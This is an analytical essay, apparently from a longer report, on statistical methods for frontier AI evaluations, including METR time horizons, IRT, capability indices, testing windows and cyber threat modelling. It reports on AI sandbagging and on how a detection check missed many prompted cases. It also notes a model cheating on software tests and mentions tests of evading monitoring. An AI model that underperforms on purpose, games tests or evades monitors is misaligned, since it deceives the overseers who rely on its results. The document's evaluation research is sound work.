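Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, times their attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. Where it has no usable timing, it relies on an expert's figure, as it did for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of January 2026. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve for each AI model:

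log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

P is the model's chance of success, and t is the time a human takes to do the task. METR estimates α and β from the model's passes and failures. The log-odds on the left side are zero when P is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the value of t at which α equals β log₂(t).

GPT-5's horizon is around 2 hours and 17 minutes. If its β were 0.6, an invented but plausible value, it would have a 35% chance of success on a task twice that long and a 65% chance on one half as long. It would have an 80% chance on a task of about 28 minutes, a fifth of the horizon.

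A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI model.

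METR's formula closely resembles the IRT formula, in which the log-odds of success are a(θ − b). If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a human takes on the task, METR's log-odds are β(log₂ h − log₂ t), so log₂ h replaces ability and log₂ t replaces difficulty. Because METR measures difficulty by timing humans instead of estimating it from a response matrix, it can place a new model on the scale without any other model's results and report the answer in minutes instead of standard deviations.

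METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. The curve also has no discrimination parameter for individual tasks. It fits β for each AI model, not for each item as the two-parameter IRT model does with a, so it can't identify a task that strong models fail and weak ones pass.

Other evaluators express results in human time too. The UK AI Security Institute did so for mathematics problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview attaches human hours to the cut-offs on its automated research tests. In one test, speeding up a language model's training more than fourfold counts as four to eight hours of human work. Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold. Anthropic reports these scores but does not use them for the verdict, because recent models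 pass nearly all the cut-offs.

### What a fuller statistical model changes

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tested the straight line against METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve, that could only rise. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one, while a five-hour task is much more difficult than a 30-minute one. AI models need a smaller gain in ability to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

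Their second statistical model is a full IRT model, in which each task has a latent difficulty that depends partly on human time, partly on the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and partly on the task itself. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs of one AI model on one task therefore carry much less information than six independent results, and the IRT model accounts for this by giving them less weight.

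To test whether their more complex models predicted better, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held out about a fifth of the 79 task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the held-out families. Both models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes the figures that matter for current verdicts.

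When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their IRT model, the results were almost identical to METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). They matched METR's figures more closely than the time horizons from the same IRT model did. METR's chart therefore seems to have been tracking latent ability accurately, but the labelling of its axis in minutes is off for models in the flat stretch.

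Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but it is less informative about the future than it seems. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used another IRT model to fit four growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Longer tasks and real research work

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers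 judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are closer to what automating research would involve. But staff must again judge the results, which automatic scoring had made unnecessary, and the time people take is harder to measure on longer tasks. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had pointed out that longer tasks are not guaranteed to follow the same near-straight relation. The curve may have another flat stretch further up, where a large jump in the horizon would again mean little.

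OpenAI has begun to publish similar figures for its own work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that need two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's summary doesn't convert these rates into a time horizon, but METR's formula gives a rough one. A line through each month's two points crosses 50% at about 50 minutes for March and a little over two hours for October, which would be a doubling time of about five months.

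Two hours is far below what METR's tasks suggest for recent models. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours as early as February, though with a very wide margin of error. This comparison is between different companies' models, and my line through two points is too little evidence for a verdict, but the gap has an obvious explanation.

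METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, unlike most research work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models at scale. Task length may explain some of the difference, but the kind of work probably matters too, and a single time horizon doesn't show its effect. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts people make by extending METR's chart.

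### Anthropic's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single item and fits an IRT model to whatever scores exist, so the index can continue after older benchmarks saturate. However, its units have no meaning outside the index, so a score can't be explained to a minister the way a two-hour time horizon can.

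Anthropic introduced its own version with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It counted the same model with and without written reasoning as two models. Few models and benchmarks link the internal and public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch AI's. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score especially uncertain.

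Anthropic wanted the index mainly for its slope, because one criterion in its policy is whether AI is making the company's progress twice as fast. It plotted the index against time and, using only models that set a new high, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The acceleration is the ratio of the later line's slope to the earlier line's. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 20 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before the latest release, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

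That range includes the doubling in the policy, yet Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It accepted that progress had sped up but denied that AI was the cause. Staff who had made the main advances said in interviews that they had done so without much help from AI. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to substantiate in public. Technical staff estimated in a survey that their own productivity gain was about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger for progress to double. Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions alone, and found them overstated.

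Anthropic's remaining argument is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help that earlier models gave in building it, and any help from Mythos Preview would appear only in its successors. A slope test is therefore about one generation too late to judge the newest model, which is a limit of the method itself.

Anthropic says it reached this verdict mainly because daily use suggested that the model was not close to replacing research staff. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement after talking to employees and watching their work. The index gave Anthropic a reason to ask whether AI was speeding up its research, but the company relied on staff judgement to answer that question. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

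Later assessments kept using the slope estimate. In May, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, so under Anthropic's own rule it added no point to the trend. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by autumn, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. The 1.88 for Mythos 5.2 looks like the same kind of estimate, since it also came with 100 refits of the statistical model.

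METR also used the index when it investigated Anthropic from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR obtained a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the Haiku figure because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning.

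### How far to trust a ratio of slopes

For the April card, Anthropic calculated error bars on the index by refitting it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars show how much the score depends on particular benchmarks, but not how it would be affected if the whole collection favoured tasks that Anthropic's models do well. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

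METR raised two further doubts, according to Infobae. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, so the index may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio even if the recent pace were normal.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has points that always stand for the same amount of ability, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. Without such a measure, one can't say that progress has doubled. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. If each point gained in the second year stands for half as much ability as each point gained in the first, the pace of progress hasn't changed.

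IRT doesn't remove the problem. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, leaves the ratio of slopes unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale changes it. IRT assumes a logistic formula, which fixes how the scale is stretched. I still expect a large ratio to mean something when it holds up across several breakpoints and sets of benchmarks.

 

A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

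### IRT on tests of safe behaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues come closest to the psychometrics of human testing, and they recommend that frontier developers and evaluators adopt their method. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, but this is a research paper, not an account of how the institute tests models.

Their eight benchmarks have 5,255 items in total. Besides tests of refusal, they include OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA, which rewards truthful answers.

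Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks all measure one quality called safety. If they did, a model that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

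Refusal strictness is the clearest example. Model abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

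The contextual harm factor is less convincing. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are also the only two that score answers by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect that scoring method. The authors describe the factor names as summaries of the statistical pattern, not as validated qualities.

To build short tests, they estimated the item parameters on three-quarters of the models and tried the tests on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Careful selection therefore helps mainly when an evaluator can run very few items, as is usual with long cyber or biology tasks.

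Their check for sandbagging has a similar limit. When the researchers told models to be extremely cautious on the whole test rather than part of it, the pattern looked like that of an ordinary, very cautious model, so the check flagged only 35% of runs. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of runs of every kind.

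But a new frontier model has no earlier estimate to compare against. Evaluators could compare it with snapshots from its training, if the developer supplies them, but this would not detect a model that had learned to underperform before the first snapshot. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts to make models underperform, and a model trained to hide its ability might be harder to detect.

### Expert forecasts

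In an early use of forecasting in dangerous-capability work, Google DeepMind commissioned outside forecasters in 2024 to predict when future models would reach given levels on its tests. Such forecasts need a test that will still be in use when those models arrive, but they don't need a latent scale. This is a real constraint because tests saturate and get retired, as OpenAI's two abandoned biology tests illustrate.

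METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study on the broader question of what would follow if AI greatly sped up AI research, for example if years of progress took only months. The answers could help a government or company prepare, but an evaluator can't use them to determine whether a particular model has reached a threshold. The forecast with the most direct effect on a verdict is still the one behind Anthropic's securities filing in November.

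### Why AI research came first

An index suits Anthropic's research threshold because that threshold is partly about a rate, and the company can compare two slopes without deciding what any particular score means. Its biology thresholds and OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity are about what a model can help someone do or what it can do to a target, so using an index for them would first require choosing a cut-off score.

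Anthropic also had little to build from scratch, because Epoch AI had already published a method, an implementation and results for hundreds of models on general benchmarks. A team that wanted a biology index would need many models' results on biology tests, and would have to collect most of those results itself.

Human time is a better guide to difficulty in software than in many other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. But on video understanding, METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success, and Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time is also harder to apply in laboratory biology, where an experiment can take a week because cells grow slowly,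 while the step where a novice fails takes a minute and depends on practised manual skill.

These explanations fit cybersecurity less well, because many cyber tasks have automatic scoring, people can be timed on them, and METR's suite already includes some. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber-specific index. It put Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend. The data and the method were therefore available even to an outside group working from public evidence.

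The cyber index could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, because a model seven months ahead of the trend can still fail against hardened systems, and one exactly on trend can succeed. To determine that, developers would have to run the index on targets of known difficulty, including some hardened ones, and find the score at which models begin to break into them.

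## Do short testing windows and professional habits explain it?

Calibrating a cyber index on hardened targets would take time, and outside testers often get access to a new model for a week or less. They may only have time to measure pass rates. Habit could also contribute, if evaluators keep to methods they know and their readers understand.

### How long testers have the model

The blogger miclchen compiled testing periods from system cards and testers' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The periods below for Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from that compilation. METR and SecureBio published their own dates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* covers SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that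 Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

| Tester | Model | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5 (2025) | Up to four weeks |
| UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | A week or less |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days |
| US institute | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | One week |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days |
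| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 8 days |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 4 working days |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | None |

OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five working days with Astra, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. He expects the shortage of time to get worse.

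OpenAI's own staff had longer with Astra, including the 25 days between OpenAI announcing its first finding on 7 August 2026 and announcing the verdict.

The US government also influenced release dates in 2026. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* says OpenAI released the model over several weeks, at first only to users the White House had approved. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the government was blocking Claude Mythos 5 at the time. A staged release can give testers more time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards after the limited release had begun. But testers can't count on extra time, because no law requires outside testing or sets how extensive it must be, as NPR notes. Executives of six companies have signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor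 or evaluator.

### What has to wait for the model

Before testers have the model, they can write the tasks, time people on them, collect experts' scores, run older models on the tasks, and estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination from the results. Almost the only steps that have to wait are running the tasks on the new model, looking for the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance, and grading its work.

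In its eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran four sets of biology questions at least ten times each. One set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions, so the model answered more than 3,000 times on that test alone. SecureBio also ran 12 kinds of agent task, most of them many times, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. Item response theory (IRT) could have shortened the question sets but not the scientists' conversations, and SecureBio evidently had time to run the question sets repeatedly.

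The repeated runs also add less information than they seem to. SecureBio gives the virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. An error that small can only describe variation in the model's results between runs. Treating the 322 questions as a sample of all the virology questions SecureBio could have asked gives a standard error of up to 2.8 points, and running the same questions again barely reduces it.

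Elicitation takes up more of the window. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, recommends that testers adjust prompts and settings on one part of a test and take the final score from another. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the score. Suppose a tester has 100 tasks, tunes on 75 and scores the model on the other 25. An adaptive test that needed only 10 of those 25 would cut the total by 15%, from 100 tasks to 85, and the percentage would be smaller if the tester ran the tuning tasks several times.

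Grading can take time too, because evaluators must decide which runs count as passes before they can use them in a statistical model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The Decoder reports 11 hours under one treatment and far above 16 hours under another. On SEC-bench Pro, a test in which models look for flaws in browser software, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had a second AI agent check each solution.

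The statistical work, by contrast, needs little or no time with the new model. SecureBio runs its knowledge tests on one model after another, so it already has the older models' answers when a new model arrives. It could estimate the difficulty of its questions from those answers at any time.

SecureBio could also make better use of its experts' answers. Many experts answered only some of the questions, but SecureBio still ranks GPT-5.5 against them. On its hardest knowledge test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered two questions in their own field. An IRT analysis would put experts who answered different questions on one scale and give a very wide margin of error for the expert who answered two. SecureBio could run this analysis before a testing window opens or after it closes.

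Time pressure determines which tests get done. The UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that it could not complete its agentic tests of whether GPT-6 Astra can evade monitoring, and that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It still had time to complete four non-agentic tests, including the one it used to estimate the model's mathematics time horizon, which places the model on a scale of difficulty.

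Lack of time is an even weaker explanation for why evaluators rarely use forecasts. An evaluator can extend a trend before the next model exists. If short testing windows determined which methods evaluators use, evaluators should rely on forecasts more, because forecasts are one of the few kinds of evidence they can prepare in advance.

### One task after another

Adaptive testing can reduce the number of test items needed, to about ten per benchmark in one paper with UK institute co-authors. But it chooses each item based on the last result, so the items can't be run at the same time, which may limit how much it helps in a short testing window.

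An adaptive test that chooses ten eight-hour agent tasks one after another takes 80 hours, while running a hundred such tasks in parallel takes eight. The adaptive test uses a tenth of the computing but finishes three days later. If a person also has to grade each result before the test can choose the next task, and does so once per working day, the ten tasks take two weeks, which is longer than the four working days SecureBio had with Astra.

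Some cyber tasks take even longer. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours in all, so a tester with six calendar days could complete only three attempts of that length in sequence, even running day and night.

Evaluators also have the software to run many tasks at once. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has made Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud at very large scale, available to others, including at least one government unit. An evaluator with that software and enough money has little reason to wait for one result before starting the next task.

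Testers can avoid much of this problem by running tasks in rounds and choosing each round's tasks based on earlier results. The GRE similarly adjusts the difficulty of a whole section based on the answers in an earlier one. Three rounds of ten eight-hour tasks, with the tasks in each round run at the same time, would take 24 hours plus grading and use 240 hours of computing instead of 800. That would fit into every window in the table except the last.

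*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* describes another solution, which is to select a small set of informative items once and reuse it for every model. On the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, this saved up to 99.0% of the testing, compared with up to 99.7% for adaptive selection. At those rates, a bank of 5,000 items would shrink to about 50 instead of 15, but a tester could run all 50 at once. However, a fixed set suits the models on which the researchers selected it. A much stronger model might pass every item, so the set would need some items well above the level of current models.

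A tester who runs fewer tasks also has to defend the choice. NAAIMES says whether less computing-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice is an open research question. When a missed capability could be catastrophic and a hundred tasks finish as quickly as one, running all of them is safer. This explains why a well-funded tester might not bother with adaptive testing, but not why the tester would then count the passes instead of fitting an IRT model to the same results.

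### New tasks need new calibration

Evaluators can estimate item difficulties in advance only if they reuse the same items, and many tests don't last long. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two cyber tests because models had saturated them, and it replaced a third with other tests and expert assessments. It had already dropped one question set from its AI research tests after a review found problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. METR introduced an expanded set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the set as nearly saturated.

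The computing for a new calibration is expensive, but it could be finished in a day. Running 100 new eight-hour tasks on ten older models would take 8,000 hours of computing, and if all the runs happened in parallel, the results could be ready the same day.

A harder problem is that older models' results may reveal very little about the difficulty of new tasks. Evaluators add tasks because the old ones have become too easy, so the new ones are often beyond the older models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 21 of the 22 challenges that OpenAI based on its internal software, and those failures don't show which challenges are slightly too hard for it and which are far too hard. OpenAI would have needed other information, such as how long people take on the 21 challenges, to know their difficulty before Astra arrived.

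METR uses human time for this purpose, but a main author of the time-horizon paper, writing for METR in January 2026, called both building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive" and said the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. This is a real obstacle to calibration, but it comes more from money and the pace of AI progress than from how long testers have with a model.

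### Why METR kept its statistics simple

The author's notes also give four reasons for using plain logistic regression, the two-parameter curve behind the time horizon. The author thought that a more flexible curve would be better for measuring horizons at success rates other than 50%, but the team had not adopted one because:

- the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought, included as a check on the main result;
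- the team wanted its methods to be easy to understand;
- there were too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters;
- a more sophisticated method would take longer to run, and METR's analysis already fits the curve about 300,000 times, mostly to calculate confidence intervals.

The last reason is the weakest. If each fit took a tenth of a second, 300,000 fits would take just over eight hours on one processor. A method ten times slower would take three and a half days, or less than two hours on 50 processors. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis later showed that both a flexible curve and an IRT model were feasible.

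The first reason is stronger than it may seem, because it concerns what METR wanted to find out. The author considers the most important results to be the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, and the date when AI models would reach month-long tasks if the trend continued. The exact horizon of any one model mattered much less. The same reanalysis confirmed that a simple curve is good enough for that purpose.

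A threshold verdict, however, concerns a single model, and the simple curve can mislead in that case. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope (β) of 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Its successor is better at long tasks and just as good at short ones. This flattens the fitted curve, so the 50% horizon might rise to three hours while β falls to 0.4. The 80% horizon would then fall by a third, to about 16 minutes, even though the successor is no worse at any task. The author describes this effect and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone who has enough tasks and wants to measure higher success rates.

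One reason to use a simple method is that the people who act on an evaluation have to trust it, and they are often not statisticians. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards and the company's leaders decide. A simple method is easier for them to question and for outsiders to reproduce. But people can understand a result without understanding the method behind it, as most do when they hear there is a 70% chance of rain. An evaluator could use IRT and report only the estimated chance that a model is above a cut-off.

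Simple results can also give a false impression of precision. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower end. The author complains that many people overstate how precise such estimates are, and says the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

### Separate research cultures

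METR's author knew of better methods and had reasons not to use them, but other evaluators may never have considered them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into six paradigms, whose researchers often work in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's work. It separates "evals", the tradition behind most dangerous-capability tests, from "construct-oriented" evaluation, which is meant to measure underlying abilities and draws on psychometrics.

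OpenAI's revision of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, shows some of this separation. OpenAI kept the "highest-signal" tasks and replaced those that were saturated or had low signal. A psychometrician would call this item analysis and report each task's discrimination. OpenAI seems to have seen the same problem and solved it informally, and it reports only that it kept the best tasks.

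The separation is far from complete, though. Two researchers at the UK institute helped write the IRT study of safety benchmarks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now report a capability index. Habit can explain why percentages remain the default and why such an index appeared only in 2026. It explains less well why organisations that already know the methods use them for one kind of risk but not for another.

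### What guidance and policies ask for

Evaluators also have little outside pressure to change. NAAIMES uses some psychometric vocabulary when it asks testers to define the "construct" they want to measure, justify why a test measures it, and check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard. Its more conventional statistical advice is to use power analysis (calculating how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size), run each item several times, and report standard errors or confidence intervals. It does not ask for latent-ability models or forecasts.

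It also covers only automated tests that already exist. It excludes agentic tests, expert assessments, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and threshold verdicts depend heavily on these. A tester could follow every recommendation and still have no guidance on turning a score into a verdict. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agentic capabilities.

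AISI also summarises advice from the French institute INESIA for testers with limited time. They should first work out which decision their results will inform and which results would change it, then start with lightweight tests to see whether anything is worth investigating further. A short test built with IRT would suit this initial testing well, but AISI does not mention one in its summary.

Judging by SecureBio's description of its own practice, the AEF-1 standard deals mainly with access, independence and disclosure. Testers disclose how long they had access to the model and whether that limited their conclusions, but they can choose their own statistical methods.

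The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more demanding. As NAAIMES notes, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means results hold outside the test conditions, which is close to what predictive evaluation tries to establish. The code also calls for developers to forecast when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached, but they can choose how to make the forecast.

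Company policies mostly require less. The main exception is Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which led the company to build its capability index. It relied largely on experts for its biology thresholds. It made both judgements about the same models under the same release deadlines, so neither a shortage of time nor unfamiliarity with the methods can explain the difference.

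## Do tests built around specific threats leave room for a common scale?

The thresholds may explain the difference. Anthropic's biology thresholds, unlike its research threshold, are about particular people causing a particular kind of harm. Evaluators prepare for such thresholds with threat modelling. They name an actor, a harm and the steps between them, then build tasks for the steps where a model's help would matter most.

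### From a threat to a set of tasks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a detailed example from cybersecurity. It starts from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, plus records of past incidents, and picks seven typical attacks, such as phishing and ransomware. It then divides each attack into stages, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final goal.

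They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. Speeding up a stage that was already easy changes little, but a model that replaces months of expert work can change who is able to attack. The researchers chose 50 unpublished challenges that test the bottleneck skills. The last step is to use a model's results to estimate how much it would reduce the time, effort or expertise each stage requires.

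The test model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, or 22%. It succeeded on 40% of the attempts that involved avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting a flaw. The model is obsolete, but its uneven results illustrate why threat modellers distrust a single score. Defenders need to know which stage of an attack has become easier for attackers, and they can't learn that from the overall score.

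The same exercise can also produce a threshold. In the running example of *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), the threshold is that an AI system can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. An evaluator can test that directly by running the code against the security products the target uses. If every threshold were this concrete, evaluators would hardly need to estimate a latent ability.

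Most thresholds cover many possible attacks, and evaluators can build tests for only a few of them. They have to generalise from the tasks they ran to the ones they didn't, and a common scale is one way to do that.

### Why an average can mislead

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of its threat scenarios. Under such a rule, enabling one scenario is enough to reach a threshold, but within a scenario the attacker usually has to complete every step. An average score over tasks doesn't reflect either of these conditions.

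Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, write the second rule as a product:

P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)

Two hypothetical models each attempt an attack with five steps. For simplicity, a model's chance of success on each step doesn't depend on the outcomes of earlier steps.

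| | Steps 1–4, each | Step 5 | Average per step | Whole attack, model alone | Whole attack, expert does step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 90% | 10% | 74% | 6.6% | 52% |
| Even model | 74% | 74% | 74% | 22% | 24% |

Both models average 74%, but the even model completes the attack more than three times as often as the uneven one. In the last column, the attacker is an expert who succeeds at step 5 in 80% of attempts without help, and the uneven model is more than twice as dangerous as the even one. No single ranking of the two models is therefore right for both attackers. This matters for policies like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which have one biology threshold for help to novices and another for help to experts.

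If step 5 were hard for every model, an IRT analysis would give it a high difficulty and correctly predict the low success rate. The problem arises when different steps are hard for different models. The simple Rasch version of IRT would then give the two models in the table the same ability if they took the same items, because it uses only the number of passes.

Real models do differ in this way. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Newer models do at least as well on the rest, so a single scale describes the general trend, but it can still be wrong about the one step that blocks an attack.

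### Steps that depend on one another

IRT also assumes local independence, meaning that once a test-taker's ability is known, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) explains that the chance of passing two items is then the product of the two separate chances. It also describes a common violation. If a student runs out of time at question 20, every later question goes unanswered, however easy it was. Similarly, an attacker who fails at an early step never gets to attempt the later ones, however easy they are.

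AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, show how large the effect can be. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

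If the steps were independent and the model passed each one 69% of the time, it would finish about once in 160,000 attempts. A pass rate of about 96% on each step the model reaches fits the results better. That gives a 30% chance of finishing and an average of about 18 steps completed. The 69% figure is so much lower because steps the model never reached are counted as failures.

An evaluator who entered the 32 steps in a response matrix as separate items would make the same mistake. A single failure at step 10 would appear as 23 failures, so the ability estimate would be too low and its margin of error far too small. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) lists overestimated reliability and biased item parameters among the known results of ignoring such dependence.

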